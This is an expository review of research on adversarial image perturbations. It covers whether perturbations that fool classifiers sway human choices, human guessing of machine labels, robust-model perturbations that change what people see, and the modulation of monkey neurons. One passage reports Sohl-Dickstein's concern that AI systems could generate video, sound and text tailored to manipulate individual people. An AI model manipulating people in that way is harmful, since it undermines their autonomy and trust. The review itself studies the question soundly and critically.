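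In a version of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted copy 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention models. Both rates are reliably above chance, and they don't differ significantly (p = 0.062). Because two such different designs both predicted human choices, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that a resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex can't be the main reason the perturbations influence people.

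The images are therefore the likely common factor, but the researchers inferred this by elimination and did not test whether varying a particular image statistic changed people's choices. The two kinds of network also learned from the same labels, so the experiment can't distinguish general regularities of natural images from features useful for sorting them into ImageNet's categories.

In Experiment 5, the researchers used each kind of network to perturb the same photograph towards the same target, then asked 396 people which copy looked more like that target. People chose the self-attention copy 60% to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval), a much stronger preference than in any earlier experiment. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, many of them aligned with edges in the photograph. Across 415 pairs, people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had more edges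 (rank correlation 0.16). The self-attention model also relied slightly more on shape. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, its measured preference for shape was 46.9%, against 41.7% for the convolutional model.

Veerabadran and colleagues take this to suggest that self-attention models may represent images more as people do. But Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard of Experiment 4, because both copies had the same target and people answered only one question about them. Anyone who preferred crisper lines would therefore choose the self-attention copy every time. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but the edges could still explain the result. In the version with two questions, where a general liking for edges would cancel out, the advantage of self-attention shrank to one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

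Brain data give little support to the shared-sensitivity account for standard models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used existing scans of people looking at natural scenes, focusing on brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. It tested whether small targeted perturbations shift a model's responses along directions that are meaningful in the brain, and reports brain-like directions in robust models but not in standard ones. According to the paper, the effect of such perturbations on the brain itself remains unknown. These findings are compatible with a lean of a few points, because a slight overlap between standard networks and human vision would be enough to produce it.

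### Why networks react more strongly

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four reasons why the same perturbation affects a network so much more than a person. Networks learn from still photographs, which don't capture the variety of what people see while growing up. Most image classifiers learn only to assign labels, while people also use vision to reach for things, find their way and recognise faces. A typical classifier has at best an implicit representation of depth and of separate objects. Most also lack the feedback and sideways connections of the visual cortex.

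For each of these, the researchers cite work in which engineers made networks more robust by adding what was missing: more training data, several tasks at once, explicit information about depth and objects, or connections like those in the cortex. The lack of each is therefore a plausible cause of the networks' weakness. But the cited work doesn't show that these four things protect people, and Experiments 2 to 5 didn't test any of them.

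In the paired task, people still leaned towards the target when they could look for as long as they wanted. So feedback evidently doesn't remove the influence of a perturbation, though it may reduce it.

In 2026, Reznik and colleagues found that even with more of the right kind of training, robust classifiers still agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

### From a two-point lean to whole populations

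Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person can still be reliable across a population. Software can generate perturbations automatically, so someone could apply them to very many images. If a million people had to choose between the two omelette photographs with perturbations of 2 levels, about 520,000 would choose the predicted one.

This arithmetic holds only when people have no other basis for choosing. That was the case in the paired task, where the question also drew attention to the one way in which the perturbations made the copies differ. Outside a laboratory, people choose between different products, candidates or headlines, and they usually have reasons to prefer one. When people named single images, the picture gave them a reason for their answer, and the perturbation made little difference. A statistically reliable effect may still be negligible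 compared with everything else that affects a decision.

The researchers measured only responses within the task, not whether an altered picture changed what people bought, clicked on, remembered or believed. They acknowledge that they did not test practical consequences directly. They give the example of a photograph of a politician altered to look slightly more cat-like, and leave open whether a perturbation could make the politician look more trustworthy. All the participants were in North America, and the researchers did not record their age or sex, so the results can't be used to tell whether some groups are more susceptible than others.

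In his talk, Sohl-Dickstein says he fears that AI systems will learn to generate video, sound and text that manipulate a particular person, and he presents the paired photographs as a reason to take this more seriously. The experiments support one step of that argument, since patterns computed entirely on machines predictably affected people. But nobody tailored the perturbations to individuals, and the measured effect was a few percentage points on a question about cats. A test closer to his concern would show altered and unaltered versions of the same picture to randomly chosen visitors to a real website and compare what they did next.

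## Whether people can guess what the machine saw

In the paired task, people gave their own judgement, though some may have tried to guess the machine's. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked participants to guess the machine's answer. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants then saw pictures that had produced such answers and chose the label they thought the machine had given.

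Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments online, with 200 new participants in each of the first seven and 400 in the last. They dropped anyone who did not finish or who typically answered in under a second. The images came from published attacks on classifiers, none of them designed with human vision in mind.

### Nonsense patterns, altered digits and disguised objects

Five of the experiments used "fooling images", which start from abstract patterns rather than the photographs used for adversarial perturbations. A program varies a pattern and keeps the changes that raise a classifier's confidence in a label, such as "baseball", until that confidence is close to 100%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who published these images in 2015, described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

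Forty-eight of the fooling images contained regular shapes, such as a golden blob that AlexNet, an influential early classifier, labelled a bagel. In Experiment 1, participants chose between the machine's label and one drawn at random from the other 47. Someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" only because bagels are golden, so Experiment 2 offered the machine's first and second choices, in this case "bagel" and "pretzel". Experiment 3a offered all 48 labels at once. Experiment 3b used the same 48 labels but asked participants "What is this?", with no mention of guessing a machine's answer.

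Another eight fooling images looked like coloured television static, but a close look reveals a small shape in each, often near the centre. In Experiment 4, participants saw all eight alongside a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that matched best.

The other three experiments used altered versions of things that people could recognise. Experiment 5 used 100 handwritten digits that a network misread after up to 14% of their pixels were changed. Participants chose from the nine digits other than the original. Experiment 6 used photographs with a perturbed patch in the bottom right corner, covering about 2% of the pixels. One patch made a network classify a daisy as a jaguar. Experiment 7 used computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures, such as an orange that a network labelled a power drill, and showed each from three angles. In Experiments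 6 and 7, participants chose between the machine's label and a random one, with example photographs of both.

People agreed with the machine more often than chance in every experiment. Zhou and Firestone mainly report how many participants and images scored above chance. The average agreement in the table comes from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which reanalyses their data.

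| Experiment and images | Answers offered | Participants analysed | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 48 patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74.2% (50%) |
| 2: same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% | 61.6% (50%) |
| 3a: same patterns | 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% (2.1%) |
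| 3b: same patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10.0% (2.1%) |
| 4: 8 images of static | 8 images for each label | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29.0% (12.5%) |
| 5: 100 altered digits | 9 other digits | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16% (11.1%) |
| 6: 22 photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73.5% (50%) |
| 7: 106 objects, 53 per person | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 78% | 59.6% (50%) |

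### How 10% agreement became 90% of participants

In Experiment 3a, a person guessing at random among 48 labels would match the machine on one of the 48 images, on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted participants with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that by this method 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched it on half the images or more. On average, they matched it on about five of the 48, nearly five times the chance rate.

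Zhou and Firestone report that 89% of participants matched the machine's answers on the 100 digits more often than the chance rate of 11.1%. About the same percentage would do so if every participant had only a 16% chance of matching the machine on each digit, about five points above chance.

A stricter count requires each person's score to be statistically distinguishable from guessing. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, an April 2019 blog post, applied this test to Experiment 1 and found that 81% of participants and 85% of images passed, down from 98% and 94% under the looser count.

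The journal that published the critique by Dujmović and colleagues also published the peer review, in which Firestone is a named reviewer. He evidently wrote the longest comments, which defend the original count with an analogy to dieting. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, it is wrong to claim that the diet is totally ineffective, even if most lose very little. Zhou and Firestone wanted to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and a count of people above chance is reasonable for that purpose. But the count doesn't measure how much people and machines agree, and readers can easily think it does when they see "88% of subjects" beside the word "agreement".

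### The choice of images and of wrong answers

Agreement also varied widely between images. In Experiment 3a, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. Zhou and Firestone's 79% implies only ten such patterns, presumably because they did not require each image's result to be statistically significant. A few patterns looked like the object the machine named, such as the one labelled "chainlink fence". Others had a feature of the named object, such as the repeated rectangles in the pattern labelled "computer keyboard".

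For three-quarters of the patterns, people's most common choice was not the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone had reported that the machine's label was among people's five most common choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. Both results fit the idea that most patterns suggest several possible objects to people rather than one.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this in the first of five new experiments, each with 200 online participants. They offered four labels for each of ten patterns. Half the participants saw the machine's label with three random ones, and the other half saw it with three that shared a visible feature with the image. The three alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the machine called a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

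With random alternatives, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time, twice the chance rate of 25%. With the competing labels, agreement fell to 28.5%, which was only slightly above chance, though still significantly so. Both conditions used the same images and machine labels, so only the change in wrong answers could have caused the drop. A person who sees "something orange and glowing" can rule out most random labels, but has to guess when all four options are glowing objects.

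The researchers picked the competing labels by their own judgement, which could have made the task unusually hard. But the network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including those competitors. Zhou and Firestone's safeguard, using the machine's second choice, was weaker than it looks. When a network gives its first choice over 99% of the probability, its second choice gets less than 1%, and there is no reason to expect that label to be the one people find most tempting.

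In the second new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues varied the images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had produced five patterns for each category, and 100 people chose which of the five looked most and least like the named object. New participants then saw either the best or the worst pattern for ten categories, with random alternatives. They agreed with the network at a rate well above chance for the best patterns and significantly below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. If the network had learned roughly the human idea of a penguin, any pattern it confidently labelled a penguin should have looked at least a little like one.

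### Where agreement disappeared

The remaining experiments looked for images on which people would not agree with the machine at all. In one, 198 participants chose among ten labels for four kinds of fooling image. They chose the machine's label about 26% of the time on patterns made to fool ImageNet classifiers, compared with 10% expected by chance. On patterns made to fool a handwritten-digit classifier, agreement was slightly above chance if the patterns had regular shapes and indistinguishable from chance if they looked like static.

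Dujmović and colleagues then made their own static for ImageNet classifiers. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or a more recent network, ResNet-18, was over 99% confident of a category. Participants saw three such images with photographs of the target object and picked the one that matched. They did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better on any single image. In Zhou and Firestone's similar test, participants had scored above chance on all eight images, but that static came from a different search method and contained small visible shapes. Most adversarial perturbations rely on the gradient method, so this failure is more relevant to them than the earlier success.

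In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way, because people might agree more with images that fool many networks than with images that exploit the quirks of one. The reviewers had asked for a related check, since disagreement between people and a network would prove little if two networks disagreed just as readily. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but below chance when they had to choose between competing labels. With competing labels, two randomly chosen networks gave the same answer over 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks.

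Two choices in this experiment favoured disagreement. The first author removed patterns that plainly showed the named object, and the competing labels came from a preliminary study in which 20 people said what each pattern looked like. Removing genuine pictures of an object is reasonable in a study of adversarial images, and the networks had the same competing labels available. Still, below-chance agreement is unsurprising because the competing labels were based on what other people said they saw.

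### What each side can still claim

Zhou and Firestone can still claim that people get some information from these images about how a classifier will label them, because the reanalysis found average agreement above chance in all eight of their experiments. According to the published review, Nguyen himself accepted that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. Zhou and Firestone can also still suggest, more broadly, that people and machines give weight to at least some of the same image features, if those features can be as simple as a colour or a repeated rectangle.

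The results of Dujmović and colleagues support their claims that agreement between people and networks is modest, depends heavily on which images and wrong answers researchers choose, and disappears for some images that networks classify with near certainty. They also conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways, but the evidence for this is less complete. All ten networks in their last experiment were trained on ImageNet, and a reviewer had asked how networks trained on separate collections of pictures would compare. If those networks also disagreed with each other, some of the gap between networks and people might come from differences in what they learned from rather than in how they process images.

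Neither side has shown that people see what the machine's label describes. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images, or could have named the target class without a list of options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A classifier can't express that difference, because it has to give its best label even if it doesn't fit. When Experiment 3b asked "What is this?", agreement barely changed, which suggests that people weren't relying on special beliefs about machines. But those participants also had to pick one of 48 labels, so they couldn't answer "an abstract pattern".

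The difference between guessing a machine's mistake and making it is clearest for the altered digits. Participants could see that an image showed a 4 and were asked which other digit a machine might have mistaken it for. Similarly, a teacher can guess that a child misread a 4 as a 9 without misreading it too. Defining adversarial examples is also a problem for the blog reanalysis, because if an altered image really looks like the machine's answer, the machine has arguably made no mistake for people to share.

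### Perturbations spread over every pixel

Zhou and Firestone used altered images that all had visible marks or textures. They doubted that people could see a gibbon, even in a forced choice, in the famous panda image, where the perturbation changes every pixel slightly. They thought such images matter less for comparing minds with machines, for two reasons. A small rotation or rescaling often restores the correct classification, and people may miss the pattern only because their eyes aren't sharp enough.

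They proposed instead a "knowable noise" conjecture, which predicts that people will tend to judge that an altered image resembles its target class if the perturbation is visible, the attack works across different systems and conditions, and the system under attack recognises ordinary images as well as people do. The results of Dujmović and colleagues challenge this. Their 20 patterns were visible and each fooled at least nine networks, yet people preferred other labels when plausible ones were available. The conjecture could still be defended on the grounds that people saw some resemblance, because they favoured the machine's label over random ones. The results can be read either way because the conjecture doesn't specify how strong the resemblance must be or what the alternative labels are.

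Dujmović and colleagues also reject the limits of human eyesight as the main explanation for the difference between people and machines. The same program produced some patterns that people could match to the machine's label and others that they couldn't, and there is no obvious reason why only the second group should depend on invisible detail. Some attacks make changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose, but people don't treat them as a reason to change their answer. In the later paired task, photographs perturbed by 2 brightness levels biased people's choices by two points, so people do pick up some information from faint perturbations, although far too little to see the object in the machine's label.

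### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) sets out the distinction behind the guessing task, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, and performance is what the system does when someone tests that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error, because they still know the past tense of "swim", whereas a person who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks competence in it.

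Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds that can't all take the same test. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing of gravity. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float, they stared at them longer than at supported ones, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference between minds. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence.

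Firestone recommends comparing people and machines by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. As examples of the first two, he cites the artificial retina that Elsayed and colleagues used and his own study with Zhou, in which people had to choose from a classifier's labels. Researchers have since applied the distinction to language models, as in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024).

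It is hard to decide which limit on people's answers is fair. AlexNet must choose from 1,000 labels, many of which fit a golden blob about as well as "bagel" does. A person choosing between "bagel" and one random label has a much easier task. Experiment 3, which used 48 labels, comes closest to the network's situation, and agreement there was 10%. The two-label experiments made the comparison fairer by not letting people answer "none of these", but less fair by removing most of the plausible wrong answers.

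Lepori and Firestone applied the distinction to sound in *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2020). They used a method that strips a spoken sentence of the features a speech-recognition program doesn't need, leaving garbled noise that the program still transcribes. In earlier research, no listener could write down the hidden messages. Lepori and Firestone instead asked listeners to choose between two answers, so guessing would give 50%. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and kept about 77% of them after checks on attention and sound quality. Listeners picked the real clip over the same clip played backwards 70.6% of the time, and correctly judged whether a single clip was speech 62.2% of the time. They chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase, such as "milk" after "It is no use crying over spilled", 67.6% of the time. The figure was 67.8% when the options appeared only after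 the clip had finished, and 69.8% on trials where listeners played the clip only once. They also solved 64.6% of spoken sums such as "six minus two".

Transcription had therefore underestimated what listeners could hear, although their understanding was still incomplete. If each listener either understood a sum completely or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they understood about 29% of the sums. For the missing-word tests, the researchers had selected the 20 phrases that earlier listeners most easily identified as speech. The sounds were clearly audible, so the experiments did not test attacks that use frequencies beyond human hearing.

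The speech study is stronger evidence of hidden competence than the fooling images are. Each clip began as an English sentence, so a listener who answers "four" to "six minus two" has recovered part of what the speaker said. Static generated to fit the label "robin" didn't begin as a picture of a robin, so it may contain nothing for a person to recover. If it doesn't, a person who chooses "robin" shows only that the label was the least bad option for both the person and the classifier.

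## Small changes, computed with robust models, that do change what people see

How much an adversarial perturbation changes what people see depends heavily on the model used to compute it. Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations with a standard model and with robust models of the same design, under the same size limits. Perturbations from the standard model had almost no effect on people. At the largest size in the main comparison, perturbations from the most effective robust model stopped people from naming the animal in the original image about nine times out of ten.

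### Patterns that models use and people don't

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains adversarial examples by the patterns that classifiers learn. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) summarises the explanation: a network trained only to reduce its errors may learn "non-robust features", which predict the label but mean nothing to people, and adversarial perturbations alter these features.

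An invented example shows why adversarial training would change the perturbations. Suppose photographs of dogs and frogs differ in head shape and in a faint, fine-grained texture. Reshaping the head takes a change with a Euclidean norm of 20, while reversing the texture takes a norm of 1. A standard model uses both clues, so a program searching for the smallest change that alters the model's answer will reverse the texture in a photograph of a dog, and a person will still see a dog.

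Suppose the model undergoes adversarial training with image changes of up to norm 3. During training, a program keeps reversing the texture in photographs still labelled "dog", so the texture stops predicting the label. The model has to rely on features that a change of this size can't reverse, such as the shape of the head. Changing the model's answer then requires altering the head, and a person can see that alteration too.

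Menn and colleagues suspected that perturbations from ordinary networks also contain features people can recognise, but that noise hides them and each network captures only some of them. They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they computed perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, and averaged the 2,700 results. When people saw only the averaged perturbation, rescaled to make it easier to see, they picked the correct category from the list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

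The "correct category" here was the original photograph's category. These perturbations were untargeted, and many worked by fading the original object, for example by subtracting a shark-shaped pattern from a photograph of a shark. People therefore recognised the shark rather than whatever the networks misclassified it as. A perturbation might also trace the object's outline simply because the pixels there most affect the networks' output.

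Menn and colleagues found that the recognisable part of the changes causes much of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. Changes of about 5 brightness levels confined to the object reduced their accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack method. Changes confined to the background reduced it only to between 61% and 69%.

The researchers tested a network instead of people on perturbations from single networks. It recognised the original category in only 5.5% of them, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 56% of the averaged perturbations. So a standard model's perturbation may contain something a person could recognise, but too faintly or incompletely to be of use.

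### Nine animals and a fifth of a second

Gaziv and colleagues used nine familiar categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, they computed one perturbation to drive the model away from the correct category and eight others, each to drive it towards a different wrong one. They did this with a standard model and with three robust ones, trained at norms of 1, 3 and 10.

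The 119 participants worked online. They started each trial by pressing a button at the centre of the screen, which encouraged them to look there. A picture about 6 degrees wide then appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200 milliseconds. Participants then chose from nine labelled buttons, whose positions changed every time. They had no time limit, and no mask followed the picture, so the conditions were much easier than in the brief-viewing experiment of 2018.

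The researchers corrected the results for inattention. Each session included ten pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person should always name correctly. If someone presses buttons at random on a fraction γ of trials, and the observed rate of some answer is p̂, the rate when that person is paying attention is

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The average γ was 4.9%, so an observed rate of 57.6% would become 60%. The correction made little difference to the results.

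| Change to the photograph, with a Euclidean norm of up to 30 | People's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% wrong |
| Random noise | 13.4% wrong |
| Some of a photograph of the target animal blended in | Target named no more often than on unaltered photographs |
| Perturbation from the standard model | Hardly any extra errors, and no shift towards the target |
| Perturbation from a robust model, away from the original animal | About 90% no longer named the original |
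| Perturbation from a robust model, towards a target animal | About 60% named the target |

The last two rows use the robust model trained at a norm of 3. The 60% result is the more informative one because guessing would produce any one target only about 11% of the time.

Photographs from outside the models' training collection gave similar results. People named the target 51% of the time for photographs of the same nine animals from other sources, and 55% of the time for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. The rate was 70% when the starting image was pure noise, although for some targets the result often didn't look convincing. Noise contains no other animal to compete with the target, and participants had no "none of these" button.

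The model trained at a norm of 1 was less effective than the one trained at 3. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because the model trained at 1 could still have relied on faint patterns that take a change of 2 to reverse. The account doesn't explain why perturbations from the model trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less than perturbations of the same size from the model trained at 3.

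Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network of the same design, trained from a different random start. Neither the people nor this network had been used to compute the perturbations. The perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as the network's. This probably overstates how much more robust people are, since two networks with the same design and training images are likely to share weaknesses that people lack. If researchers could compute perturbations directly on human vision, smaller ones might be enough to disrupt people's answers. Reznik and colleagues later found that robust models are also imperfect stand-ins for people.

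### A small norm does not make a change invisible

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* describes perturbations with norms up to 30 as small, although changes of that size can be visible. The limit comes from a test with random noise, in which people's errors in naming the animal had barely risen at a norm of 30. The supplement marks this point as a "human perceptual threshold", but the researchers asked people to name the animal, not to say whether the picture looked noisy. Noise of this strength typically shifts each colour value by about 20 of the 256 brightness levels, which makes a photograph visibly grainy but leaves a dog recognisable.

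The blended pictures are another example of how a change can be visible without affecting how people categorise a picture. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of 30 produces a blend of about 77% of one and 23% of the other. The second photograph would often be visible as a faint overlay, yet the blends didn't make people name the target.

In the paired task of Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations computed with standard models could reach a norm of 28 on the same 0 to 1 pixel scale, yet people made few errors when naming single pictures with changes of that size. The large difference in effect therefore comes mainly from the pattern of the change rather than its size.

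A Euclidean limit also lets the program concentrate the change where it has the most effect. If it alters only a quarter of the picture, each value there can shift by about 39 brightness levels. The program may still change every pixel, so one reader, commenting on a forum post about the paper by Gaziv and colleagues, was mistaken in describing the question as how few pixels must change to make a dog look like a bird.

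The same reader called the results "creepy stuff reminiscent of Deep Dream", a Google program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects until eyes and animal faces appear all over a picture. This is one person's impression, but it fits the researchers' report that perturbations towards two animals at once combined recognisable features of both, rather than just putting one animal beside the other.

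Participants could probably have noticed that something was odd about many of the pictures, but nobody asked them whether they did. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and had no original to compare it with. In the detection studies, people noticed changes of 16 levels (a norm of about 24 in a picture this size) between 42% and 88% of the time, but those studies used other kinds of attack. A beak-like shape on a dog might look less like tampering than speckle does, or it might attract more attention.

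### Whether the picture now shows another animal

When most viewers call an altered picture of a dog a bird, their answers alone can't show whether they are mistaken or the picture now looks like a bird. The viewing-time experiment offers some evidence that it does look like a bird, because a fleeting false impression should have caused fewer errors at 800 milliseconds than at 200, and the error rate barely changed.

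This suggests that many of the perturbations add visible features of another animal to the picture. When most people identify a picture as the target, the program seems to have edited the photograph rather than fooled the viewers. Other pictures may be mixtures, with a dog still recognisable beneath features of a bird.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that changes people can't see will deceive them. Surprisingly, though, a photograph needs only a small change in total pixel values before most people name another animal. This result also complicates tests of robust classifiers, which normally treat the original label as correct. If a classifier and most people both call an altered photo of a dog a bird, it makes little sense to count the classifier's answer as an error.

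### Recordings from monkeys and predictions from brain scans

A change might affect the brain without altering what a person reports. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested whether altered photographs could control neural activity in three macaques. They recorded from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Each electrode generally picked up several neurons.

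On the first day, the researchers recorded the monkeys' neural responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust model to predict the activity at about ten neural sites and used it to alter new photographs. The changes were meant to alter predicted neural activity rather than a classifier's answer, for example by raising the activity at one site while leaving the others unchanged. On the second day, the researchers showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs and measured the actual responses.

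In one experiment, one site fired 54 to 294 times per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. A second site, with an ordinary range of 78 to 223, averaged 252. A third averaged 152, near the top of its ordinary range of 27 to 164. In four further experiments with more complicated goals, the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations of the ordinary responses, about two and a half times the unwanted shift. The measured effects were smaller and less precise than the model had predicted.

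Gaziv and colleagues describe these alterations as "nearly imperceptible", but they judged this only by looking at the pictures themselves. The search limited the predicted side effects on other sites, not the size of the pixel changes. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze near a dot, so the recordings can't show whether the altered photographs looked different to them. If the photographs looked the same, many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same visual experience. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

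*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* also concerns the brain, but all its results for altered pictures are model predictions. It fitted the models to existing brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs, then altered photographs to change the predicted brain responses.

The main tests used perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 5 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 3 brightness levels if spread evenly. The paper reports that a pilot experiment put this below the level at which people detect noise, but gives no detection rates. Perturbations of this size drastically changed the predictions of standard models, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little effect. Robust models were much more stable, and changing their predictions by as much took larger perturbations. When the target was a brain region that responds to faces, these larger perturbations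 made the pictures look more or less face-like.

The paper treats the standard models' instability as a sign that they differ from the brain, because a change people can't see shouldn't alter a good model's predictions of brain responses. The monkey recordings weaken this assumption. If hardly visible changes can push neurons beyond their ordinary range, a good model of the brain should predict some large responses to them. The standard models may still be wrong about which changes have that effect. The paper found that perturbations computed with these models rarely transferred to other models, which suggests that many of them are wrong. To settle the question, researchers would need to scan people while they look at the altered photographs and ask them what they see.

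### Images on which people disagree

In the nine-animal experiment, 60% of answers named the target. This could reflect differences between pictures, with everyone seeing the target in six out of ten, or between people, with six out of ten seeing it in every picture. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from at least two people per picture, which is too few to distinguish these possibilities. They list which of these changes work on everyone as an open question.

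Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied differences between people directly, mainly with handwritten digits. They generated new images rather than making small changes to clear ones. They used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and steered it towards images that were ambiguous to classifiers. With one method, they looked for images that a classifier rated equally likely to be, say, a 3 or a 7. With another, they looked for images that one classifier confidently labelled a 3 and another a 7.

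After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. They counted an image as successfully ambiguous if at least 80% of answers named either of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. Images averaged about six answers each, so a single answer for the second digit could be enough, and that answer might have been a slip. A high rate of disagreement by this measure therefore doesn't show that people read digits in consistently different ways.

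Models adjusted to each person give better evidence that people differ consistently. A model trained further on everyone's answers predicted individual choices about 20 percentage points better than the original model, and then training it on one person's answers added about 5 points. The personal adjustment improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants, but most of the total improvement came from what participants have in common.

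Wei and colleagues then tested 18 new participants in a laboratory, arranged in 18 pairs with each person in two pairs. They fitted a model to each person's answers to about 500 images, then generated about 180 new images for each pair, designed to make one member see one digit and the other member another. Pairs split between the two intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than in the first round. When they did split, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 points more often. The first-round images weren't designed for these people, so about half of the splits on those images should have gone in the intended direction. On that assumption, about 62% of the splits on the personalised images did.

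## Robust classifiers and people compared on the same images

Perturbations computed with robust models can change what people see, so adversarial training evidently makes classifiers rely on some of the features that people use. Robust classifiers may still answer differently from people, either by failing on images that people recognize easily or by keeping the same answer when a picture has plainly changed.

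### Accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and count an image as correct only if the model withstands all four.

Swin-L was the strongest of the four robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used. Its accuracy fell from 79.7% on ordinary photographs to 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4 levels, but people made few errors naming pictures even at 16 levels. The perturbations people saw came from other systems, whereas AutoAttack uses the model's own gradients. Even so, the model appears far more fragile than people.

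Progress has slowed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. One of its lists uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories such as "horse" and "truck", and limits attacks to changing each colour value by at most 8/255 of its full range. A standard model on the list gets 94.8% of the clean images right and none of the attacked ones. An adversarially trained model published in 2018 reached 44.0% under attack. The best result rose to 65.9% by October 2020 and to 73.7% in 2024. As of April 2026, the list had no newer entry.

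These scores are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them. The second-ranked model scores 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under a different attack. Four published defences near the bottom of the list have a robust accuracy below 2%.

Adversarial training also makes classifiers perform worse on ordinary photographs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with standard models of the same or a similar design.

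| Images and maximum norm | Robust models | Average accuracy on clean images | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss on clean images against a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column is approximate. About half of Bunzel's comparisons use a related design, because he found no published figure for the exact one. For several ImageNet designs, he also took the standard model's accuracy from an older training recipe that gives worse results than a newer one, so the true drop in accuracy may be larger. People supplied or checked the labels in these collections, so adversarial training typically makes a classifier agree with people less often on clean photographs.

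### Images that people misread too

Part of the gap in robust accuracy arises because researchers score altered images by their original labels, even when people would no longer give those labels.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how often this happens. The classifier they had trained, which leads the CIFAR-10 list, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, each categorized these altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then categorized the clean versions.

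On average, the people named about 1,675 of the altered images correctly, or 64%, while GPT-4 got 44% right. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, they would score (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or about 90.5%, on the whole test. On this estimate, about 10 of the model's 26 points of error come from images that an average person also misreads, so 100% would be the wrong target for a model meant to match human perception.

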